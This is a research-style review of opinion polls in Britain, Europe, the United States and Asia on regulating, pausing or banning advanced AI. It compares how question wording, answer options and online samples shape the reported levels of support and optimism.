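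Named endorsers and a sentence from critics seem to change support for a pause by a few points. Changing the alternative from no regulation to guardrails had a much larger effect, lowering support for the temporary ban by 42 points.

### Definitions and opinions formed on the spot

The AIMS researchers deliberately left "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" undefined, so respondents had to decide what the terms meant. As a result, 24% of respondents in 2023 thought that superintelligence already existed, and 34% thought that artificial general intelligence did. Some of those who supported a ban on "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" may have been thinking of ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, defined superhuman AI before asking about it.

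A short description of AI can probably change survey answers a good deal. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. In April, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description may have made people think of frightening machines, but its own survey also offered more answer options and had a larger sample.

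Pollsters can get different results even when their questions are nearly the same. Monmouth asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question three months later and estimated support at 70%. Both polls covered American adults, so a 15-point difference between two countries would not by itself be remarkable.

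Rethink Priorities also warns that polls on such an unfamiliar subject may collect "pseudo-opinions", meaning answers that people make up when asked. In YouGov's April experiment, for example, 43% said early in the survey that they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Later, 66% said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. Anyone worried about extinction through nuclear war is also worried about extinction, so many people must have changed their answer once the survey mentioned a specific danger.

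Concern that AI could end humanity stayed at 46% across YouGov's two polls, even though the order of questions changed. People may have a fairly stable sense of whether AI worries them but no settled view on policies such as a six-month pause. If so, pollsters should find steadier results on worry than on prohibition.

### Rivalry with China

A common objection to a pause in the United States is that China would overtake the country. The chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* in Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report on American attitudes to AI includes an early experiment on this rivalry.

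All respondents read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article. One version quoted a national security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. A third included the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. All respondents then rated two statements, one favouring more investment in military AI and the other favouring cooperation with China, even if the United States lost some advantages.

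Only the Musk article had a clear effect, which the researchers put at a 27% reduction in agreement with military investment. The article about staying ahead of China had little effect, possibly because everyone had already read about an arms race. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, so a single clear result deserves some caution, particularly as Hawking's similar warning also had little effect.

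Many Americans saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. Agreement that the United States should cooperate with China was almost unrelated to agreement that it should invest more in military AI, with a correlation of −0.05. Among those who agreed with cooperating, 29% also agreed with investing more.

The experiment was about weapons and cooperation, so it doesn't show how mentioning China would affect support for a pause. The AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll gives some hints, but it didn't vary whether China was mentioned. For one question, the institute told voters that, according to opponents, adversaries like China would continue "without restrictions". Support for shared international safety standards was 55%, the lowest of the eight questions that gave both sides' arguments. But in a question that mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors, 69% preferred a focus on safety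 review, and only 19% preferred helping American companies move quickly.

Researchers could easily test the effect directly by asking two random halves of a sample about the same pause, with a sentence about China in only one version of the question. In China, the sentence would be about the United States.

### Regulatory options in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a survey experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels, with at least 2,000 in each country.

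They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal combined three features:

- its purpose was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation
- either governments or technology firms would develop it
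- it would apply either nationally or internationally

Since the features vary independently, researchers can estimate how much each one adds to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

Across all seven countries, a safety purpose raised the chance that respondents picked a proposal by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. These averages include the 43% or so of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. In the other pairs, respondents must have picked the safety proposal about 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.06 / 0.57).

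Respondents also picked the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as being about safety did. Random assignment cancels out this effect in a conjoint experiment, but it can bias an ordinary poll that always lists its options in the same order.

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China. The estimate for China was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). It became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg removed the survey weights, so the result is better described as a weak preference for safety than as no preference.

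Differences in who answered could explain some of the gap. People who had high incomes, high education and professional jobs favoured safety 8.5 points less than others did. High earners made up 35% of the Chinese sample and 48% of the Indian one, compared with about 13% in Britain, Germany and the United States, and the weights did not correct for income. But only about 11% of the whole sample had all three characteristics, so this probably explains a small part of the gap. Inattention is not a good explanation for the Chinese result, since fewer respondents failed the attention check in China than in any other country except South Africa.

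A simpler question in the same survey gives a very different ranking. When respondents rated from 1 to 7 whether AI requires regulation, China had the highest average, at 5.59, followed by Britain at 5.54. The United States averaged 5.40 and India 4.77. Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to every kind of proposal. The researchers attribute this to differences in how people use rating scales, so they regard the choice between proposals as the better measure.

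Which country appears more supportive can also depend on whether support is measured by the average score or by the share who agree. After adjusting for age, education, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, Lundgren and Tallberg found lower average agreement with regulation in China than in Britain. Yet Chinese respondents were more likely than British ones to agree, meaning they gave a score of 5 or above, because their answers were bunched more closely together.

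No proposal in the experiment would have paused or banned anything. A person who favours safety over innovation may still want development to continue, so the results can't be used to estimate support for halting AI. They are more useful as evidence that the ranking of countries can change with the type of question.

### Comparing answers to different questions

Suppose a pollster in one country asks whether companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI, and a pollster in another asks people to choose between a temporary ban and guardrails. If people in both countries had the same views as American voters in June 2026, the first pollster would report 82% support and the second 21%, a 61-point gap due entirely to the questions.

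Real polls usually differ less than this, but the smaller effects can add up. A poll that quotes famous supporters, leaves out people without an opinion and asks for agreement with a bare statement will probably show more support than one that does none of these things. A reader can't subtract a standard amount for each, because most estimates come from the United States and the tendency to agree with statements varies between cultures.

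Even identically worded options can mean different things in different countries. The European Union already has an AI law, so "no regulation" would mean repealing it, while many Americans might take "no regulation" to describe roughly what they have now. More Europeans might therefore choose a ban over no regulation, even if they don't want a ban any more than Americans do.

A better comparison would repeat the experiment in each country and compare how much support changes as well as how high it is. For example, pollsters could ask a random half of each sample to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, and the other half to choose between the same ban and guardrails. If support for the ban were 42 points lower with guardrails as the alternative in the United States, but only 15 points lower in Britain, more of the British support would be for the ban itself.

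## British and continental European polls on restricting advanced AI

In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, 60% of British adults supported banning AI that is smarter than humans. Pollsters in continental Europe have often asked about regulating AI but rarely about stopping it. The most relevant recent result comes from France, where 42% wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it.

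### The ControlAI poll

YouGov interviewed 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported the results in February, just before an international AI summit in Paris. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists support for ten proposals, several of which ControlAI promotes.

| Proposal | Support (%) |
|---|---|
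| Make developers prove that their systems are safe before release | 87 |
| Require the government's AI Safety Institute to test advanced models | 82 |
| Hold companies legally accountable for harm from AI | 82 |
| Monitor large clusters of computers | 76 |
| Prohibit AI that could escape its environment | 75 |
| Give the AI Safety Institute the powers of a regulator | 74 |
| Halt the "quick development of superintelligence" | 73 |
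| License AI developers | 71 |
| Prohibit AI that could improve itself | 63 |
| Prohibit smarter-than-human AI | 60 |

The descriptions in the table are paraphrases, because ControlAI's summary doesn't include the full questions. It also leaves out how many people were opposed or unsure. The paraphrases sometimes differ in substance. ControlAI describes the 87% as support for "a safety regime for AI development", while Perrigo more specifically describes a law requiring companies to prove their systems are safe before release.

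The 60% is a better measure of support for a ban than the 73%, which is the hardest figure to interpret because halting the "quick development" of superintelligence could mean stopping it or only slowing it. Superintelligence is by definition smarter than humans, so anyone who wanted to stop it altogether should also have supported the prohibition on smarter-than-human AI, but support for that prohibition was 13 points lower, at 60%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% of the sample wanted to halt "quick development" and did not support the prohibition, so some of them probably had a slowdown in mind.

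Even that figure combines people who want different things. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that nobody should pursue superintelligent systems "until we know how to prove that they're safe", which describes a conditional ban. Neither ControlAI nor Perrigo mentions such a condition in describing the prohibition. A respondent who agreed with Miotti might have supported it as the closest option available, or rejected it as too strict.

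Support was higher for bans that named a specific danger. More people would ban AI that could escape its environment (75%) than AI that is smarter than humans (60%), perhaps because an escape is plainly bad, while a very intelligent machine might also be useful. The two bans could restrict developers in much the same way if nobody knows how to contain AI that is smarter than humans.

The 60% support for the ban is probably too high for ordinary survey error to account for the majority. The simple margin of error for 2,344 people is 2.0 points, and even an error of 5.8 points, the average for opt-in samples in Pew Research Center's comparison, would leave support at 54%. A bigger problem is that the question offered no alternative to the ban. American support for a temporary ban was 42 points lower when the alternative offered to voters was guardrails rather than no regulation, and ControlAI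 has not published a similar test for Britain. At least 27% of the British sample (87 − 60) supported proof of safety but not the prohibition, so guardrails would have had some appeal.

### What the UK Compass adds

Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights' *UK Compass* reports on a larger YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, conducted in December 2025. The researchers interviewed extra members of some ethnic minorities and voters in marginal constituencies, then weighted the sample to match the population. They give a margin of error of 2.7 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 1,320 people.

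In this survey, 69% of respondents were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. When asked to choose, 85% preferred stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines.

The survey did not really test whether Britons want AI controlled rather than halted. Someone who wanted to outlaw superintelligence would have chosen stronger laws, and so would someone who only wanted labels on fake videos. Respondents also considered six policy trade-offs, on independent oversight, digital sovereignty, copyright, child safety, digital identity and access to health service data, but none included a pause or a ban as an option.

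According to the *UK Compass*, the 85% continues a steady rise in support for regulation, and the agreement between studies shows that the result does not depend on the wording. The claim of a steady rise is based partly on a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, in which support for regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024–25. That is good evidence of change. But the 85% comes from a different question, as does the 89% who told the Ada Lovelace Institute in late 2025 that safety should take priority over speed. Much of the apparent rise from 72% to 85% could be due to the wording.

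The survey is more informative about what worries people. Just over half of respondents (51%) were extremely concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Respondents thought AI would probably reduce their privacy and replace low-paid workers, and both prospects worried them. They found biological weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons frightening but less likely. A ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent deepfakes or protect privacy.

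People aged 55 and over were more likely to be concerned than those aged 18 to 24 (78% and 63%), and women were 10 points more likely to be concerned than men. White British respondents were more likely than people from ethnic minorities to want strong regulation (86% and 79%).

Few people trusted those who would have to carry out a ban or guardrails. Only 18% had any trust in the government's ability to control AI, and in the ControlAI poll 9% trusted technology bosses to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. Distrust of companies is a reason to support a ban, which depends less on their good behaviour than guardrails do, but distrust of government is a reason to doubt both policies, because ministers would have to enforce either one.

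### Rising worry in 2026

In a December 2025 survey, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Only 18% trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions.

In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine Western countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Between 9% and 16% in each country picked robots or AI, while 53% to 65% picked nuclear war. People can be concerned about a danger without ranking it among the three most likely causes of extinction, so the 75% is not the share of Britons who expect AI to cause human extinction.

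Several surveys in 2026 suggest that British opinion is becoming more negative:

- In April, King's College London found that 48% of people aged 16 and over would rather avoid AI, 41% were afraid of it and 24% thought it was positive for humanity.
- The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that adults increasingly believe that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. About a third thought it could put their own job at risk, rising to nearly half of those under 50.
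- In September, after a week of prominent warnings about AI, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing concern. Ipsos' *Britain's tech anxiety reaches record levels as public scepticism grows* (2026) covers anxiety about technology in general.
- Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants.

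Britons' use of AI has probably grown along with their worry about it. In October 2026, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half the public used AI weekly. A YouGov research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues, based on surveys from the second half of 2025, had reported 33%, though the questions may have differed. In the April survey, 43% of people expected to use AI in future and 26% did not.

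This growing worry may have raised support for a ban, but not necessarily, since many worried Americans did not want development to stop. A pollster could find out by repeating ControlAI's question about smarter-than-human AI word for word.

### Comparing Britain with the United States

Four British poll results have American counterparts close enough to compare. Three come from surveys that asked the same question in both countries.

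| Question | Britain (%) | United States (%) | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI even if this slows it, or let it develop freely? | Regulate 78, develop freely 8 | Regulate 71, develop freely 14 | Same question, YouGov, 2025 |
| Overall view of AI | Favourable 25, unfavourable 38–39 | Favourable 25, unfavourable 38–39 | Same question, YouGov, August 2025 |
| Effects of AI on society so far | Negative 46 | Negative 50 | Same survey, Mandate, 2026 |
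| Pace of AI development | Too fast 65, too slow 2 | Too fast 63, too slow 2 | Similar questions, *UK Compass* (December 2025) and Pew Research Center (February 2026) |

The two publics feel very similarly about AI. The two-point difference on pace is well within the margin of error, and the pollsters used different kinds of panel. The four-point difference on AI's effects is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce if Mandate, the pollster behind the third comparison, interviewed about 1,550 people in each country.

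The clearest difference is on regulation. English and colleagues asked whether it mattered more to have effective government regulation, even if AI progressed more slowly, or the freedom to develop new technology, even if the industry faced looser rules. Support for regulation was seven points higher in Britain than in the United States. If YouGov interviewed about 2,000 Britons and 1,000 Americans, the margin of error on that difference is roughly four points before allowing for weighting, so the gap is probably real. Britons and Americans feel almost the same about AI itself, so Americans may just be warier of government regulation.

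There is no equally good comparison for a ban. Support was 60% in the ControlAI poll and 63% in the 2023 AIMS survey, which asked Americans about banning smarter-than-human AI. But the American figure leaves out people with no opinion, so support across the whole sample may have been below 60%. The AIMS question was also specifically about "artificial general intelligence", and it was asked two years before the ControlAI poll. The Future of Life Institute's 64% is no better as a comparison, because it combines two answers to a multiple-choice question.

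Each country has a majority for prohibiting smarter-than-human AI in at least one poll, but the polls can't show which majority is larger. British and American respondents gave similar answers on pace and overall sentiment, which is a reason to expect similar support for a ban. However, the seven-point gap on regulation shows that countries with similar feelings about AI can still differ on policy.

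### Attitudes to regulation on the continent

English and colleagues gave people in several continental European countries the same choice between regulation and free development. The last column of the table below excludes people who chose neither option.

| Country | Regulate (%) | Develop freely (%) | Neither answer (%) | Regulate, among those who chose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78 | 8 | 14 | 91 |
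| Spain | 73 | 16 | 11 | 82 |
| United States | 71 | 14 | 15 | 84 |
| Germany | 59 | 19 | 22 | 76 |
| Romania | 55 | 20 | 25 | 73 |

Germany and Romania had the lowest support for regulation of all the countries in the study. The 19-point gap between Britain and Germany is partly because more Germans chose neither answer. Among people who did choose, the gap is 15 points. Unfamiliarity with AI may not explain this, since 83% of Germans in YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) said they understood what AI is at least fairly well. Some Germans may have thought that the European Union's AI law already regulated AI effectively.

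Spain was the most positive country about AI, with 37% viewing it favourably and 20% unfavourably, yet its support for regulation was about as high as in the United States. People who like AI may want it regulated so that they can use it safely. A more optimistic public will therefore not necessarily oppose restrictions, although optimism may well reduce support for an outright halt.

Mandate's 2026 survey found a similar divide between English-speaking and continental publics. The pollster questioned nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries, according to Social Europe. On the continent, 35% thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 46% in Britain and 50% in the United States. Between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or didn't know.

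The article in Social Europe suggests that continental Europeans are less negative because Europe does not lead the race to build advanced AI and has yet to see the job losses that Americans attribute to it. Local data centres are also less controversial there. About 63% of Americans thought one next door would be bad news, and the shares in continental countries were between a third and a half as large.

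These explanations fit the United States better than the rest of the English-speaking world. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 31% to 36% of people in the four English-speaking countries, including Australia and Canada, expected AI's drawbacks to outweigh its benefits, compared with 14% to 27% in the five western European countries. But Australia doesn't lead the AI race. Shared English-language news and social media may be part of the reason, though neither survey tested this.

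The article also concludes that the public wants "rules, not bans". It reports no question about a ban, so "not bans" is the writer's own judgement. That judgement may be right, but people who think AI is already harmful could reasonably want either rules or a ban.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) describes a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, found that about a third of respondents were hopeful about AI, a third were fearful and the rest were in between. Those who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the current rules by three to one. That ratio doesn't establish a majority, since it could mean 45% against 15%. The published findings also cover AI companions, education and jobs, but not a pause.

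The least demanding question drew the most agreement. *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, reports that 91% of respondents agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management", with 92% agreeing in Europe and 91% in the United States. The Centre for the Governance of AI and its partners surveyed 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries, including Britain, in January and February 2023.

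Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that people are inclined to agree with a statement like this, and argue that changes over time are more informative. Between 2018 and 2023, the share of Americans who totally agreed rose from 52% to 71%. In Europe it rose from 53% in 2017 to 68%, although the earlier European question covered robots as well as AI.

The 91% agreement that AI needs careful management is evidence that hardly anyone wants AI left entirely alone, but it does not measure support for stopping AI. Someone who wants to build superintelligence as soon as possible could sincerely agree with the statement, as could someone who wants to ban it. The fieldwork also ended before the release of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause.

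### Direct questions about stopping AI

There is very little direct evidence on whether continental Europeans want a pause or a ban, and most of it comes from France. In Germany, Italy, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, the large surveys cover regulation, trust and the effects of AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment included Germany, but none of the proposals it tested would have stopped development.

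The older French poll, Cluster17's *Regard des Français sur le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), surveyed 2,242 adults online on 15 and 16 April 2023 for the magazine *Le Point*. When asked what should happen to the development of AI, 80% wanted to regulate it, 8% wanted to prevent it, 6% wanted to leave it free, and 6% didn't know.

That 8% is far below the 57% to 61% of Americans who had supported a six-month pause in YouGov's experiment a few days earlier. The gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries because the polls asked about different policies. The French option was to prevent the development of AI, with no limit on the kind of AI or the duration, while the American question concerned a short pause on some kinds of development. French respondents could also choose regulation, which the American question did not offer. Among the French respondents,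 28% considered AI a danger to humanity and not a form of progress, so at least 20% thought it was dangerous but did not want to prevent its development.

Support for preventing AI was higher among respondents without the French school-leaving qualification, the *baccalauréat* (13%), than among those with at least five years of higher education (3%). It was also higher among people who had voted for Marine Le Pen in 2022 (14%) than among Emmanuel Macron's voters (2%).

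In spring 2026, the French AI safety organisation CeSIA published *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, a poll conducted by OpinionWay. In it, 8% of respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it sharply or pause it temporarily.

Half the sample must have given some other answer or none, though CeSIA presents the result as a nation united against faster development. CeSIA also combines support for a sharp slowdown with support for a pause, so the share who wanted a pause could be anything up to 42%. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 47% of Americans wanted to slow down and 30% wanted to stop. The combined 77% is not directly comparable with the French 42%, because "slow down" is a milder policy than a sharp slowdown.

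The focus on France and Europe could also have reduced support. A French voter who would welcome a worldwide pause might see little point in a European one while American and Chinese companies continued. Nearly eight in ten respondents did favour international agreements to ban uses and capabilities of AI that threaten human life or fundamental rights. This is the strongest continental support for any kind of prohibition, but the question described the AI to be banned as threatening, so the result doesn't show how many French people think such a ban should cover superintelligence.

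In May 2026, the pollster forsa interviewed 1,002 people in Germany for the campaign group Campact. According to forsa's *Einschätzungen zur Kontrolle und Regulierung von KI-generierten Inhalten* (2026), 92% wanted stricter control and punishment of large technology companies that fail to delete AI-manipulated content. This result does not measure support for a halt, because a company could comply fully with such a law and still build more powerful models.

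## Surveys that put the same questions to Asian and Western publics

Surveys that ask the same questions in Asia and the West usually find more optimism about AI in Asia. In spring 2026, 70% of Malaysians thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 44% of western Europeans and 38% of Americans, according to Xinhua's *Ipsos study finds a majority of Malaysians see AI use positively* (2026). But Japanese opinion is close to German and British opinion, and some of the enthusiasm in poorer Asian countries seems to reflect which people there take online surveys.

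*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier research and concluded that people in China and India were often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Dreksler, Law and colleagues cautioned against applying their findings outside North America and Europe, because most of their evidence came from those regions.

### Five surveys and their samples

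Five recent surveys cover both Asian and Western countries, but only two of them have figures for China.

The research firm Ipsos has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022. Stanford HAI's annual review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, presents the 2025 results. Ipsos gave Stanford the Chinese figures separately, and they may not appear in Ipsos's own publications. Ipsos also ran a survey for Google in autumn 2025 and a nine-country survey for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which is mainly about military AI.

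*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey that did not rely on volunteers. Interviewers telephoned people in richer countries and mostly met them face to face in poorer ones. The British firm Public First ran the remaining survey. GZERO Media (2026) summarises the results but does not explain how Public First found its respondents.

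| Survey | Date | Respondents | Type of sample | Asian publics | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor | March–April 2025 | 23,216 in 30 countries | Online | Include India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand | Yes, supplied separately |
| Pew | January–June 2025 | 28,333 in 24 countries, plus 5,023 Americans | Nationally representative, mostly by phone or face to face | India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea | No |
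| Google and Ipsos | September–October 2025 | About 21,000 in 21 countries | Online volunteers, except a randomly recruited panel in the United States | India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | No |
| Nine-country Ipsos survey | January–March 2026 | 9,000 in nine countries | Online panel of internet users, with quotas for age, sex and region | China, Taiwan | Yes |
| Public First | Published June 2026 | Over 18,000 in 15 countries | Not stated | India, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore, Vietnam | No |

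### Change, benefit, excitement, nervousness and trust

The AI Monitor separately measures five of the attitudes that reports on these surveys tend to group as optimism. These attitudes don't always coincide.

More than 80% of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI products to change their daily lives profoundly in the next three to five years. Stanford HAI lists this among the signs of Southeast Asian optimism, but a person who expected to lose a job to AI would also expect a profound change.

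The question about benefits and drawbacks is a better measure of approval. Across all the countries in the AI Monitor, 59% thought in 2025 that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. Even so, someone can approve of the products and fear their wider effects. In the 2026 survey, 73% of Malaysians feared that AI would cause significant job losses, compared with 65% across all countries, although Malaysians were also unusually positive about AI's benefits. (The Malaysian sample was only about 500 people, which gives a margin of error of at least 4.4 points.)

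Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness about AI in separate statements, so a respondent can agree with both. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited in 2025, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a year, the largest increase in any country surveyed, and excitement rose slightly.

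Countries differed most visibly in how much people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. In Singapore 81% did, and in Indonesia 76% did, compared with an average of 54%. The United States had the lowest share in the survey, at 31%.

Western countries also differ a good deal from one another. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 49% of Spaniards and 42% of Danes expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 25% to 28% in the four English-speaking countries. Using American figures to represent the West therefore exaggerates its gap with Asia.

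### Japan, South Korea, India and Southeast Asia

Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The Google survey offered four answers, from "excited" to "concerned", with no neutral option. The last column below combines people who were excited with those who were mostly excited but somewhat concerned.

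| Country | Pew: more concerned (%) | Pew: equally both (%) | Pew: more excited (%) | Google survey: leaning towards excitement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 69 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 65 |
| Singapore | – | – | – | 56 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | – |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 44 |
| Poland | 37 | 42 | 15 | 56 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 47 |
| Britain | 39 | 46 | 13 | 45 |
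| France | 35 | 49 | 15 | 43 |
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 33 |

Japanese and German respondents gave very similar answers in both surveys. Japanese respondents appear more optimistic than Americans, but so do respondents in most European countries.

South Korea is the clearest case of an Asian public that is less worried about AI than Western publics. It had the lowest share of mainly concerned people in Pew's survey. South Korea and Israel were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned, though most South Koreans had mixed feelings.

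Many South Koreans expect AI to do economic damage. Pew repeated its survey in 37 countries in 2026, and АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, gives some of the results. South Korea and Australia had the highest share of people expecting AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, at 76%, compared with 71% in the United States. South Koreans were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%). Yet they were more often excited than concerned about AI, while 53% of Australians were mainly concerned.

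(Stanford HAI's text puts South Korea and Japan among the countries where over 60% expect AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. The chart that goes with this passage is about a different choice, between advancing science and protecting industries through regulation, so the claim is probably a mistake.)

Indians were much less concerned than Westerners in Pew's survey but no more excited than the French or Germans. In the Google survey they were the most excited of the four Asian publics. Public First also found Indians, Nigerians, Vietnamese and Brazilians among the most likely to believe AI would make society better. Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by the French, British and Germans.

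Southeast Asia has the highest scores in the AI Monitor, but the evidence from other surveys is weaker. Singaporeans leaned towards excitement about as often as Poles did. In Pew's survey, Indonesians, who were among the most excited in the AI Monitor, had almost the same mix of feelings as the Dutch, of whom 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited.

### Taiwan in the nine-country survey

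Jungherr and colleagues asked respondents in China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland to rate statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four statements covered benefits, such as economic growth and better government planning. Four others covered risks, including two that bear on superintelligence: that we risk losing control over our lives as AI takes over decisions, and that unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity.

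| Public | Benefits of AI (average of four) | Losing control over our lives | Existential threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.00 | 5.11 | 5.33 |
| Spain | 4.69 | 5.19 | 5.40 |
| United States | 4.55 | 5.27 | 5.59 |
| Italy | 4.45 | 5.12 | 4.85 |
| Britain | 4.37 | 5.34 | 5.60 |
| Germany | 4.25 | 5.05 | 5.03 |
| France | 4.25 | 5.31 | 5.65 |
| Finland | 4.11 | 4.74 | 5.54 |

On these figures, the Taiwanese were more hopeful than any of the Western publics and about as worried about an existential threat as the Spanish, so hope and fear can coexist in the same public. Taiwan's results can't stand in for China's, though, because the two have different political systems and news media. In both Taiwan and China, support for military uses of AI was higher than in the Western countries, and the difference in support between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller.

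Germans gave the lowest score on unemployment and one of the lowest on existential threat, possibly because they were asked whether they agreed with stronger claims. The researchers wrote the questionnaire in German, and Ipsos translated it into English and then from English into the other languages. The German statement is that uncontrolled AI development *will* be an existential threat, while the English one is that it *could* pose such threats. The statement on unemployment likewise changed from "will" to "is likely to".

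### Who takes online surveys

Poushter and colleagues found that people with more education were less likely to be mainly concerned about AI, and that young people and those who use the internet almost constantly were more enthusiastic. Online panels over-represent these groups in countries where many people are offline, so their results should overstate optimism about AI there.

The figures for India suggest this happens on a large scale. In spring 2025, only 46% of Indian adults told Pew's interviewers that they had heard or read at least a little about AI. That autumn, 86% of the Indians in the Google survey had used an AI tool in the past year. AI was spreading quickly, but not fast enough to explain that gap in six months.

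The sentiment questions allow a more precise check, because anyone with mixed feelings in Pew's survey would have had to choose a side in Google's. For the two results to match in Japan, half of the people with mixed feelings would have to lean towards excitement (16 + 28 = 44). The share needed is about 57% in Germany and France, 61% in the United States, and 70% in Britain and South Korea. The different answer options can therefore plausibly explain the different results in these countries.

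Excluding those who gave Pew no answer, about 90% of people in India with mixed feelings would have to lean towards excitement, which is possible but well outside the usual range.

The two surveys cannot be reconciled this way in Brazil. Pew interviewed Brazilians face to face and found 10% mainly excited and 37% with mixed feelings. Even if everyone with mixed feelings, and the 5% who gave no answer, had leaned towards excitement, the total would be 52%, compared with 61% in the Google survey. Enthusiasm is unlikely to have surged between the surveys, since the share of Brazilians who were mainly concerned rose from 48% to 52% in Pew's 2026 survey. Google's online sample was probably more enthusiastic than the country as a whole, and the same probably applies to online samples in India and Indonesia.

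Using volunteer panels seems to affect survey results less in rich countries. Google's American respondents came from a randomly recruited panel and its Canadian respondents from volunteers, yet 33% of the Americans and 34% of the Canadians leaned towards excitement. Pew had also found the two publics fairly similar.

Sample quality therefore explains much of the reported excitement in Indonesia and some of it in India, but not the low concern in South Korea, which also appears in a telephone survey. It does not explain trust in government either. In Pew's survey, 74% of Indonesians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, close to the 76% in the AI Monitor.

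### Agreeing with both sides

A tendency to agree with survey statements could also inflate optimism in some countries, because the AI Monitor asks people whether they agree with statements that are mostly favourable to AI.

But people who readily agree with such statements would be expected to say that AI makes them nervous too. Chinese and Indonesian respondents did not, so acquiescence alone cannot explain their high excitement. It is a more plausible explanation for Malaysia's results, where above-average shares saw more benefits than drawbacks and also feared job losses. The Google survey is less prone to this bias because respondents chose between opposing feelings, and South Koreans and Indians were still far more positive in it than Americans.

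The nine-country survey contains a rough, unintended test of acquiescence. Respondents rated the statement that their country should do everything in its power, including using military force, to prevent attacks by expansionist states. They also rated the statement that military force is never justified. A person who agrees with one should mostly disagree with the other, so the two scores should average about 4. They averaged 4.4 in the United States and between 4.5 and 4.9 in the six European countries, but 5.4 in Taiwan, where the individual scores were 5.31 and 5.48.

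Taiwanese respondents may therefore have scored statements up to a point higher than Americans because they were more inclined to agree with statements in general. The two statements aren't perfect opposites, and people in Taiwan may have read "military force" in the second as an attack on them. But a one-point difference would be more than twice the 0.45-point gap between Taiwan and the United States on AI's benefits.

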